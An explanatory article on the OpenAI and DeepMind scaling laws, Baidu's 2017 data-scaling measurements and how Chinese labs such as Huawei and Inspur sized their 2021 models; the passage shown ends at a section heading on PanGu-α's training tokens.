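# How Chinese AI developers used the OpenAI and DeepMind scaling laws to plan models and compute

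## What OpenAI found in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Two studies did the most to bring these formulas into the planning of language models. OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, published the first in January 2020. DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, published the second in March 2022 and reached a different answer on how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data. Chinese developers, from Huawei in 2021 to DeepSeek and Moonshot more recently, have drawn on this work. Some used the published numbers, and some measured their own. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know what the two papers found and which findings have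 held up.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model learns by predicting text, which its developer splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss (L) measures the model's average error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because the next word is not always predictable. The parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training changes them to reduce the loss. D is the number of tokens used in training, and C is the compute budget, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications.

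These last three quantities hang together. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and over the whole run

C ≈ 6ND.

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated compute in this way, and the estimate is still used. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checked it against a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10 per cent.

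A developer usually knows its compute budget, C, in advance from the number of chips and weeks available. With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. A model that is too large gets too little training text to make use of its capacity, while one that is too small lacks the capacity to learn from all the text it gets. The compute-optimal size lies between these extremes. Developers cannot find it by trial and error at full scale because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, they can typically train such a model only once.

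So the developer experiments on small models. It trains a few dozen or a few hundred of them at perhaps a thousandth of the final budget, records each loss, and finds the best size at each small budget. If those best sizes fall on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes, they follow a power law, and the developer extends the line to the full budget and reads off the size to build. The extension is the risky step. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude such a line can be extended, although most of the studies had trained no model above a billion parameters.

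### OpenAI's power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that the loss follows a power law in each resource, provided the others are plentiful:

- L = (N_c/N)^0.076, when only model size limits the loss;
- L = (D_c/D)^0.095, when only data limit it;
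- L = (C_c/C)^0.050, when only compute limits it and the developer divides that compute in the best way.

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants that depend on how the text is split into tokens. Because the exponents are small, the loss falls steadily but slowly with scale. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 0.95. At a given model size, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, so planners can choose a model's size first and its shape later.

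Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already measured in 2017 how error falls as training data increases, and the OpenAI paper cites their work. For planning, the important new result was how to divide a compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grows as C^0.73, while the best amount of data grows only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as many tokens. This split favours model size because larger models reached any given loss after seeing fewer tokens, and the paper concludes that "big models may be more important than big data." It followed that developers should train a very large model and stop early, at a loss about 10 per cent above its eventual value. Compared with the usual practice of training to within about 2 per cent of that value, this required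 2.7 times as many parameters but 65 per cent less compute to reach the same loss.

Later papers quote two exponents for this result, 0.73 and 0.88, and both come from Kaplan and colleagues. Most of their runs used a fixed batch (the number of tokens a model processes before each update of its parameters) of about 524,000 tokens. Plotting the best model size against the compute those runs actually used gives 0.88. But a batch that large wastes compute early in training, because it exceeds the critical batch size, above which extra tokens in the batch help little. The critical size rises as the loss falls, and their fit puts it near 94,000 tokens at a loss of 5 and near 1.1 million at a loss of 3. They therefore recalculated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch. By their formula, a run that ended at a loss of 5 had used 6.6 times the compute it needed, and a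 run that ended at a loss of 3 had used 1.5 times. The correction reduces the compute figures for small runs, which end at higher losses, by a larger factor than those for large runs, and this lowers the exponent to 0.73. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) lists 0.88 as the original fit and 0.73 as the adjusted one. OpenAI's researchers told readers to use the adjusted figure for predictions, and "the Kaplan result" refers to that figure.

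The OpenAI team offered no theory of why the laws hold. They also showed that the laws must eventually fail, because somewhere around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens the predicted loss drops below what that little data should allow. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the team noted in a list of caveats at the end of the paper that they had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stop short of convergence, a caveat that turned out to matter.

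Four months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's next large model, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The paper cited the power laws as evidence that the loss would keep improving smoothly with scale. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, and used the same number for smaller versions with as few as 125 million parameters. Other laboratories copied the pattern. By early 2022 the largest dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) included Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

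### DeepMind's three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues studied the same question with a larger set of experiments. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to answer it.

DeepMind's first method was to vary the length of training. It trained each of a range of model sizes four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and timed the learning rate's decline to end with each run. It then found which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size and the best amount of data both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

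The second was the IsoFLOP method, which Chinese developers were to take up more than any other part of the paper. It goes as follows:

1. Fix a compute budget. DeepMind chose nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs.
2. Train models of several sizes at that budget, giving each the number of tokens that uses it up exactly, so that small models get many tokens and large ones few.
3. Plot the final loss against model size. The points form a valley.
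4. Fit a parabola to the valley and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget.
5. Repeat for the other budgets, and fit a power law through the nine lowest points.

This method gave exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data. It is appealing because it needs almost no theory and requires only that each loss curve have a visible minimum.

The third method fits one formula to all the final losses at once:

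L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because language itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from using a model of finite size, and the third is the added loss from training on finite data. DeepMind's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

From this formula the best split follows by school calculus. Since C = 6ND, put D = C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone:

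L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β.

Set the derivative with respect to N to zero. After multiplying through by N, this leaves

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

In words: at the best split, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as one per cent more data. Solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The relative size of the two exponents determines how fast model size and data should each grow with compute. If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. DeepMind's α was somewhat larger than its β, so model size grows as compute to the power 0.46 and data as compute to the power 0.54.

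All three methods gave exponents near 0.5, well below OpenAI's 0.73. DeepMind also compared the two predictions directly by training two models with 10^21 FLOPs each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size OpenAI's formula gives, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the size DeepMind's first method gives. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

DeepMind's three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for the compute used to train Gopher. In the larger trial, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, the model the result is named after, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and was a quarter of its size, but it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, an exam-like test in 57 subjects, and 65.1 per cent against 54.4 on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Some of that gain may not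 have come from the new split of compute between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (the rule that turns errors into updates) and kept a more precise copy of its parameters, and those changes improved results on their own in a small-scale comparison. The trial at 10^21 FLOPs is a cleaner test of the split, although it compared only one pair of models.

DeepMind projected that a model with one billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, one with ten billion on 205 billion, and one with a trillion on 21.2 trillion. These projections led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which lets developers calculate model size from a compute budget. If training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then setting D = 20N gives C = 120N². For a budget of 10^23 FLOPs, N is the square root of 10^23/120, or about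 29 billion parameters, and D is about 580 billion tokens. GPT-3 had six times as many parameters and half as many tokens. Its budget was larger, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs according to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), but for that budget the rule still gives only 51 billion parameters, with a trillion tokens.

Applying the OpenAI formula to 10^23 FLOPs, the way DeepMind applied it to 10^21, gives about 135 billion parameters and 123 billion tokens. For GPT-3's compute budget, the formula gives about 310 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 had.

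### Why the two papers disagree

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between the two teams' results to OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, but the schedule accounts for little of it. Developers normally lower the learning rate gradually during training, which reduces the loss. OpenAI's team used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every run and measured losses partway through. At ten billion tokens the learning rate was still near its peak, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives a version of this explanation, tracing the bias to readings from early, unfinished training.

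Porian and colleagues investigated the difference between the OpenAI and DeepMind results in over 900 training runs, using two datasets and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced OpenAI's unadjusted result, then removed the differences from DeepMind's set-up one at a time and measured the exponent for model size after each change.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data | Exponent, RefinedWeb data |
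|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer at each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction was to count the compute used by a model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each of some 50,000 possible tokens. OpenAI's researchers had left this out because it is negligible in a large model, but it made up about 90 per cent of the true compute in the smallest models of the reproduction. The second correction was to the warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs from zero. OpenAI fixed it at 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than the whole of an ideal run for the smallest models. These models needed extra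 tokens to get past the warmup, which exaggerated the data needed at small budgets and made the need for data seem to grow slowly as budgets rose. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which was DeepMind's own explanation for the discrepancy, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The last correction was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. With those corrections in place, the DeepMind exponent appeared even without learning-rate decay.

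Pearce and Song (2024) approached the problem algebraically in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. OpenAI's N excludes the embeddings, the table that holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, while DeepMind's N includes them. The table grows far more slowly than the rest of the model, roughly as the cube root of its size. By their estimate, the table and the rest of the model are equal in size at about ten million parameters, and beyond a few hundred million the table makes little difference. They rewrote DeepMind's fitted formula without embeddings, simulated 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes and fitted a line to the result. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which set of constants they used. DeepMind's law therefore closely resembles OpenAI's when parameters are counted OpenAI's way and models are in OpenAI's size range. They also trained five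 tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings included and 0.74 without.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the difference in counting, while Porian and colleagues find it the largest of three causes. They differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73 and Porian's team 0.88, and the adjustment between those figures already corrects some of the error from the fixed batch. Porian's team has stronger evidence on the details, since it ran experiments at about a thousand times the compute and found a warmup problem that Pearce and Song did not look for. Both agree that the error arose at small scale, where it is easy to mismeasure, and grew in the extrapolation. Anyone who plans from small runs faces the same problems, including what to count as model size, which DeepSeek would define in a third way in January 2024.

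### The error in DeepMind's third fit

DeepMind's paper also had a flaw. Its third method should have agreed with the other two but did not quite. At Chinchilla's scale, that method's constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They were then at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in the field, and they did not have the data. DeepMind never released the raw losses of its IsoFLOP runs, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. So they took the paper's own scatter plot, read the position of each dot from the image file, and converted its colour back into a loss. This recovered 245 runs, of which they set aside five outliers. Refitting the formula to the remaining 240 gave

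L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With these constants, the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter. Two mistakes explain the original numbers. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. The DeepMind team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why DeepMind's confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. An interval that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. Epoch's interval is about 50 times wider.

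For a budget of 10^23 FLOPs, the competing formulas give these plans:

| Formula | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 135 billion | 123 billion | 0.9 |
| DeepMind, 20 tokens per parameter | 29 billion | 577 billion | 20 |
| DeepMind's third fit, before rounding | 18 billion | 919 billion | 51 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 29 billion | 566 billion | 19 |

A developer who copied the published constants would therefore have planned a noticeably smaller model than one who copied the rule of thumb, though both could say they had followed Chinchilla. The refit also predicts how much compute could be saved by departing from the older advice. If DeepMind's constants carry over to GPT-3's data, a compute-optimal model could reach GPT-3's loss with about 60 per cent of GPT-3's compute. That is a meaningful reduction, though perhaps smaller than the result's fame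 would suggest.

The central claim has survived further inspection. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the plots a second time and again found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times wider than DeepMind had reported. The IsoFLOP method has drawn criticism too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in its parabolas, which arise when the valley is lopsided or when the trial sizes do not centre on its bottom. (A parabola is symmetrical. The valley that the third formula implies is symmetrical only if α equals β.)

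Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) made the broadest check in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the model sizes in DeepMind's tables differ by up to 15.2 per cent from those calculated from the listed architectures. They refitted the law under three interpretations of the sizes and each time got a ratio of training tokens to parameters close to 20. They then deliberately altered the sizes. Multiplying them all by a constant changed the ratio but left it steady as compute grew. The best ratio drifted with compute when they added a constant to every size, or stretched the range so that large models looked larger and small ones smaller. Including or excluding an embedding table has roughly the same effect as adding a constant, and this was the kind of error that had misled OpenAI.

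Some uncertainty about the exponent is tolerable. An error of 0.025, carried across a thousandfold increase in compute, changes the recommended model size by about 19 per cent, and loss changes little near the best size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their own law that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

A more consequential limit, which *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, is that twenty tokens per parameter is the right ratio only for someone who wants the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will serve its model to millions of users also pays to run every parameter each time the model answers. It may do better with a smaller model trained for much longer, a practice known as overtraining. The first two DeepMind methods can't help it weigh that choice, because they describe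 only the models with the lowest loss for each training budget. The third predicts the loss for any number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Besiroglu and colleagues therefore consider it the most useful of the three, though unfortunately it was the one with the wrong constants.

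## Baidu's 2017 measurements of how error falls with data

More than two years before OpenAI's paper, researchers at Baidu, which runs one of China's main search engines, showed that a developer could forecast a language model's error from small experiments. The nine researchers published their measurements of how neural networks' error falls as training data increases in December 2017, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). They were addressing something like a budgeting problem. Companies improved their systems by designing new architectures, collecting more data and adding computing power. New designs depended on what the team called "unreliable epiphany", but a company can buy data and computing power, and would like to know beforehand how much improvement it will get for the money.

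Statistical theory predicted that error should follow a power law in the number of training examples, usually with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times as much data halves the error. The Baidu team found that error in real systems mostly falls much more slowly, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. No theory explained these values, so anyone who wanted the exponent for a particular task had to measure it.

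### A new model size for every amount of data

The team studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, it took a leading model, shuffled the training set and divided it into subsets, or shards, each about twice the size of the one before. The smallest held perhaps a thousandth of the data. The researchers trained many smaller versions of the model on this shard and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data, which none of the models had trained on. They then guessed how much bigger the best model for the next shard would be, trained models around that size, and repeated the process for each larger shard. In most cases they also searched over batch sizes and learning rates. They removed most of the usual safeguards against memorizing the training data so that a network's size would determine how much it could learn. The experiments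 used about 50 years of GPU time.

The repeated search for a model size is what made the curves useful to a planner. When the team held a translation model at 17 million parameters, its error fell quickly at first, with an exponent of −0.360, but towards a floor that it could not pass because the network had run out of capacity. A model of 48 million parameters behaved in the same way, with an exponent of −0.300. Taking the best model at each data size gave a longer straight line on logarithmic axes and a much shallower slope, about −0.128. (That figure is partly a projection, since the results on the largest shards drifted off the line.)

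| Task | Type of network | Measure of error | Exponent | Reduction when data double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8% |
| Language, by word | LSTM | Loss | −0.066 | 4% |
| Language, by word | Recurrent highway network | Loss | −0.070 | 5% |
| Language, by character | Recurrent highway network | Loss | −0.094 | 6% |
| Images | ResNet | Wrong first guess | −0.309 | 19% |
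| Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% |
| Speech | Attention model | Wrong characters | −0.296 | 19% |

The exponents come from the paper, and the last column is calculated from them. The exponents depend partly on how error is measured, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of how easy the tasks are. For the same image models, the exponent was −0.309 when the researchers counted wrong first guesses and −0.488 when they counted only cases where the right answer was missing from the top five guesses.

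### The language models

The team trained word-level models on between 0.1 and 40 per cent of the Billion Word Dataset, a standard collection of English text, with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words. It compared LSTMs of two and four layers with recurrent highway networks. Both are recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. Their designs differ considerably, but their losses fell along nearly parallel lines. Hestness and colleagues reported a common exponent of −0.0656, give or take 1 per cent, although their appendix lists −0.070 for the highway networks, which is outside that range. For the character-level models, one optimizer gave a loss about 5 per cent lower than the other at every data size, and the slope was nearly the same for both.

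The team concluded from this that a better architecture lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. This generalization may be too strong. In their survey, Li and colleagues compare it with 2024 work on hybrid architectures that suggests design can matter more than the team concluded.

An exponent of −0.066 is so small that halving a word model's loss would require about 36,000 times as much text, if the power law held over that range. The researchers concluded more generally that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate.

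Baidu also measured how the best model size grows with the amount of text. For two-layer LSTMs and highway networks, the best number of parameters grew as the amount of text to the power 0.69, so the best model for ten times the text is about five times as large. For four-layer LSTMs, the exponent was 0.78. For character models, it was 0.78 with one optimizer and 0.92 with the other, and the best models with the second optimizer also had roughly 8 to 11 times as many parameters.

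### Using the curves to plan

Hestness and colleagues proposed that developers use such curves to estimate how much data and computation a target would require. They gave no worked example for a language model, but one can be calculated from their results. To cut a word-level language model's loss by 10 per cent, a developer would need about five times as much text, based on the loss exponent, and a model about three times as large, based on the size exponent. If the developer passes over the text the same number of times as before, training would take about fifteen times as much computation. The developer can then decide whether to buy the machines, wait for faster ones or give up the target.

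The team also suggested that a laboratory could compare architectures on small data sets and enlarge only the best one, because architectures seemed to keep their relative positions as data grew. A hardware designer could estimate how much accuracy a faster chip would bring, or whether the larger models made practical by faster, low-precision arithmetic would make up for the accuracy it lost. A result that strayed from the line could also be a sign of a problem in training. When the word models began to drift at 10 per cent of the data set, the researchers suspected badly chosen settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. A similar problem later affected OpenAI's study, which went wrong partly because its settings did not suit its smallest models.

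The study lacks two things that later planners needed. It includes no Transformers, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models have since used. Its language models were all recurrent. More importantly, it gives no method for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and data. The Baidu team took the amount of data as given, looked for the model that suited it best, and then estimated the compute required. The largest models often exceeded a GPU's memory and the longest runs took six weeks, but the researchers treated these limits as obstacles to the measurement.

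### Why Baidu's 0.7 is not OpenAI's 0.73

Baidu's size exponent of about 0.7 is close to OpenAI's 0.73 only by coincidence, because the two numbers are powers of different quantities. OpenAI's describes how the size of the best model grows with compute, while Baidu's describes how it grows with data when compute is not a limit. OpenAI's 2020 paper also gives a similar exponent, 0.74, for how the data needed to keep a model from overfitting (memorizing its training text at the expense of new text) grow with model size.

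| Study | Relation | What is in short supply |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 | N grows as D^0.69 | Data |
| OpenAI, 2020, on overfitting | D grows as N^0.74, so N grows as D^1.35 | Data |
| OpenAI, 2020, on the best split | N grows as C^0.73 | Compute |
| DeepMind, 2022, on the best split | N grows as about C^0.5 | Compute |

In Baidu's experiments, a network that was too large for its shard could memorize the shard and do worse on new text, whereas in the later studies of compute, a model that is too large gets too little training. These are different problems, so there is no reason to expect the best model sizes in the two situations to follow the same law.

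Baidu's exponent of 0.69 in data cannot be reliably converted into an exponent in compute. The conversion would give 0.41 if every model passed over its data the same number of times, so that compute grew as N × D. But the team trained each model until its validation error stopped improving, so the number of passes could vary between models. The nearest fair comparison is with OpenAI's overfitting result. Baidu's exponent implies that data should grow faster than model size, while OpenAI's implies that data should grow more slowly. OpenAI noted this difference in its paper. Baidu's removal of the safeguards against memorizing and the change from recurrent networks to Transformers may each be part of the reason.

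Even specialists confuse these quantities. Li and colleagues, for example, present the 0.74 relation as OpenAI's rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data, but under OpenAI's actual rule, data grows only in proportion to model size raised to the power 0.37.

In a short follow-up, *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, three members of the Baidu team came closer to OpenAI's question of which model is best for a given compute budget, though they did not fix a budget themselves. Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos held the data set fixed, varied the model's width and counted the updates needed to come within 1 per cent of the lowest validation loss. In word, character and speech models alike, the number of updates fell roughly as a power of model size until it levelled off. Since the batch size stayed the same, fewer updates meant fewer tokens processed. OpenAI later based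 its preference for very large models on much the same observation. The three researchers also expected model size to grow faster than data, which agrees with OpenAI's later advice but is the opposite of what the 2017 exponents imply. They applied their findings to hardware, asking chip designers for better ways to split one model across several devices.

### The laboratory in California

These studies came from Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab in Sunnyvale, California, which the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng led from 2014. Ng's recruits included Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who now runs the American AI company Anthropic. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, the lab was unsure what to do with an applicant from biology until Gregory Diamos, who later co-wrote the 2017 study, read some of Amodei's code and urged his colleagues to hire him. Amodei joined in November 2014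 and worked on speech recognition.

The result was Deep Speech 2, a system for English and Mandarin, described in a 2016 conference paper by Amodei, Diamos and others. The paper included a scaling curve. According to Hestness and colleagues, the team trained a model of fixed size on varying amounts of speech, and the share of words it got wrong fell as a power law. (They put the model's size at 68 million parameters, while Li and colleagues put it at 38 million.) The 2017 study used the same collection of nearly 12,000 hours of speech, but varied the model size and added three other tasks.

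Amodei had left by then. He spent ten months at Google, joined OpenAI in 2016 and co-wrote the 2020 paper there. Rewon Child, another co-author, had also worked on speech recognition at Baidu's lab. The team behind the 2017 study dispersed too, mostly to American companies. Heewoo Jun went to OpenAI and helped write its late-2020 paper extending scaling laws to images, video and mathematics. Mostofa Patwary went to Nvidia and worked on Megatron-Turing NLG, and Joel Hestness went to the chipmaker Cerebras. Diamos told Connected Social Media, in *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer*, that he builds the software infrastructure needed to run applications such as ChatGPT.

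Big Technology blames the lab's collapse on turf battles inside Baidu and interference from powerful figures in China. Cheng Yanjing (2026), in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* ("What did Anthropic's founder actually go through at Baidu?"), describes a rivalry between Ng's researchers in California and the engineers of Baidu's search business in Beijing, led by Wang Haifeng. The Beijing team narrowly won an internal speech recognition contest between the two, but Ng then took over its speech group. Wang later became Baidu's chief technology officer, and Cheng writes that his 2014 team supplied most of the core of Baidu's later AI organization, including the current chief architect of its large-model infrastructure.

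### Who came first

The question of who discovered scaling laws became public after Amodei spoke about Baidu in a November 2024 interview. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a reposted news report from about January 2025, describes online discussions where some people argued that China may have begun exploring the ideas behind large models before the United States. The report cites Amodei's memory of 2014.

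His own account supports a weaker claim. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls wondering what would happen if the lab made its speech networks bigger and gave them more data, and noticing that they kept improving. But he says he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", so the impression he formed in 2014 was not a scaling law. At first he thought the pattern might be peculiar to speech. He says that language "clicked" for him when he saw the results of GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of that series, which he places in 2017. In another interview, a16z's *Improving AI*, he says he became confident that scaling would hold when he saw GPT-2 in 2019. Such recollections are poor evidence for a date.

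The 2017 paper is much better evidence, and it makes one of Amodei's remarks hard to accept as it stands. He told Fridman that the early 2020 paper "first showed it" for language, but Baidu had shown more than two years earlier that a language model's loss falls as a power law in data, using two kinds of network and both words and characters. His remark is correct if "it" means that loss also follows power laws in model size and compute, and that these determine how to spend a budget. Schaeffer and colleagues credit the two papers jointly with laying the foundation, Baidu's first and OpenAI's "soon after".

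The idea of power-law learning curves predates Baidu's study. Hestness and colleagues trace it to theoretical work of the early 1990s and to a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who trained programs on parts of a billion-word collection to choose between easily confused words. Hestness's team claimed that the breadth of their measurements across tasks and models was new, and that seems right.

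The Chinese business press has since given the story a patriotic slant. Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* (2026) ("Baidu's fiercest former employee"), a profile published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, calls Amodei's observations on Deep Speech 2 an embryonic form of the scaling laws. Baidu provided the money and data, but the researchers worked in California and in English, and most of them later worked for American firms.

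### Baidu's own models

No evidence has surfaced that Baidu used the 2017 curves to plan ERNIE, its family of large language models, though it would seem the company most likely to have benefited from the study. The abstract of its 2021 paper on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had up to 260 billion parameters, cited GPT-3 as showing the benefits of larger models. That fits Cheng's account, in which the people who built Baidu's later AI systems came from the opposite side of an internal rivalry to the 2017 researchers. It isn't proof, because ERNIE's planners could have used the 2017 results without citing them.

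The sizes of Baidu's recent models do not show whether the company used its 2017 method to plan them. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) lists ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base as having 280 billion parameters, with 14 billion active for each token, and 33.5 trillion tokens of training data. That is about 120 tokens per parameter, or 2,400 per active parameter. Baidu could not have derived these figures directly from the 2017 curves, which describe recurrent networks trained on at most a few hundred million words. Its planners could have reused the method, but they would have needed new measurements.

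## Huawei and Inspur's giant models of 2021

In 2021 Chinese laboratories competed to build language models with more parameters than the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3. Two teams published enough detail to show how they planned their models. The telecommunications company Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-α in April, and the server maker Inspur followed with Yuan 1.0 in October. DeepMind's paper had not yet appeared, so the best-known rule for dividing a compute budget was still OpenAI's. Neither team said it had used that rule, although Inspur's plan was close to it.

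### The contest over parameter counts

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. The earliest, from December 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters, and ten months later Alibaba announced a model with ten trillion.

| Model | Date | Main developers | Parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 207 billion | Dense |
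| Wu Dao 2.0 | Summer 2021 | Beijing Academy of AI | 1.75 trillion | Mixture of experts |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | Alibaba | 10 trillion | Mixture of experts |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | Dense |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | Dense |
| BaGuaLu | April 2022 | Tsinghua University, Beijing Academy of AI, Alibaba | 14.5 trillion | Mixture of experts |

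The models above a trillion parameters are all mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This lets a developer add parameters without adding much computation. Alibaba trained M6-10T on 512 Nvidia V100 chips in ten days, while Inspur used 2,128 GPUs for a dense model with a fortieth as many parameters. Outsiders could therefore learn little from a parameter count about how much training a model had received.

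Wu Dao 2.0 attracted the most publicity, and Ding and Xiao consider it overhyped. The name covered a series of separate models, though press reports described a single system that could do everything from writing text to folding proteins. No paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model.

### PanGu-α

The Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCNL), a government-sponsored institute in Shenzhen, led the PanGu-α project, according to PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction*. The other main members were two Huawei research groups and Peking University. In the technical report *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) explained their aim by comparison with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained mainly on English and offered only through limited access. They proposed a Chinese model with up to 200 billion parameters, which they believed would be the largest in the language.

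Huawei's team trained three models, with 2.6 billion, 13.1 billion and 207 billion parameters, on a cluster of 2,048 Ascend 910 processors, Huawei's own AI chip. The team said it used three sizes to evaluate how well the design scaled, but it did not fit a curve to the results or use the small models to forecast the large one. It reported that the final training loss fell from 2.64 to 2.58 to 2.49 as the models grew. The comparison is weak because the two smaller models were trained on a separate 100-gigabyte selection of text with a different mix of sources. The team also trained a model of 350 million parameters on samples of its text to find out which cleaning rules produced better data.

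The report gives no calculation behind the figure of 207 billion, but the architecture suggests where it came from. In a standard Transformer each layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is the width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. PanGu-α has 64 layers and a width of 16,384, so

N ≈ 12 × 64 × 16,384² ≈ 206 billion.

Both numbers are powers of two. The team divided the layers into 16 groups of four, spread the groups across servers, and cut the large matrices in each layer into eight slices. A model of roughly GPT-3's size that divides evenly among chips would look much like this one.

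The team tested only the two smaller models on its benchmarks. It reported a measure of prediction error for the largest model and gave samples of text the model generated. PCNL explains that this model's files took up about a terabyte, which made testing slow.

### How many tokens the largest model saw

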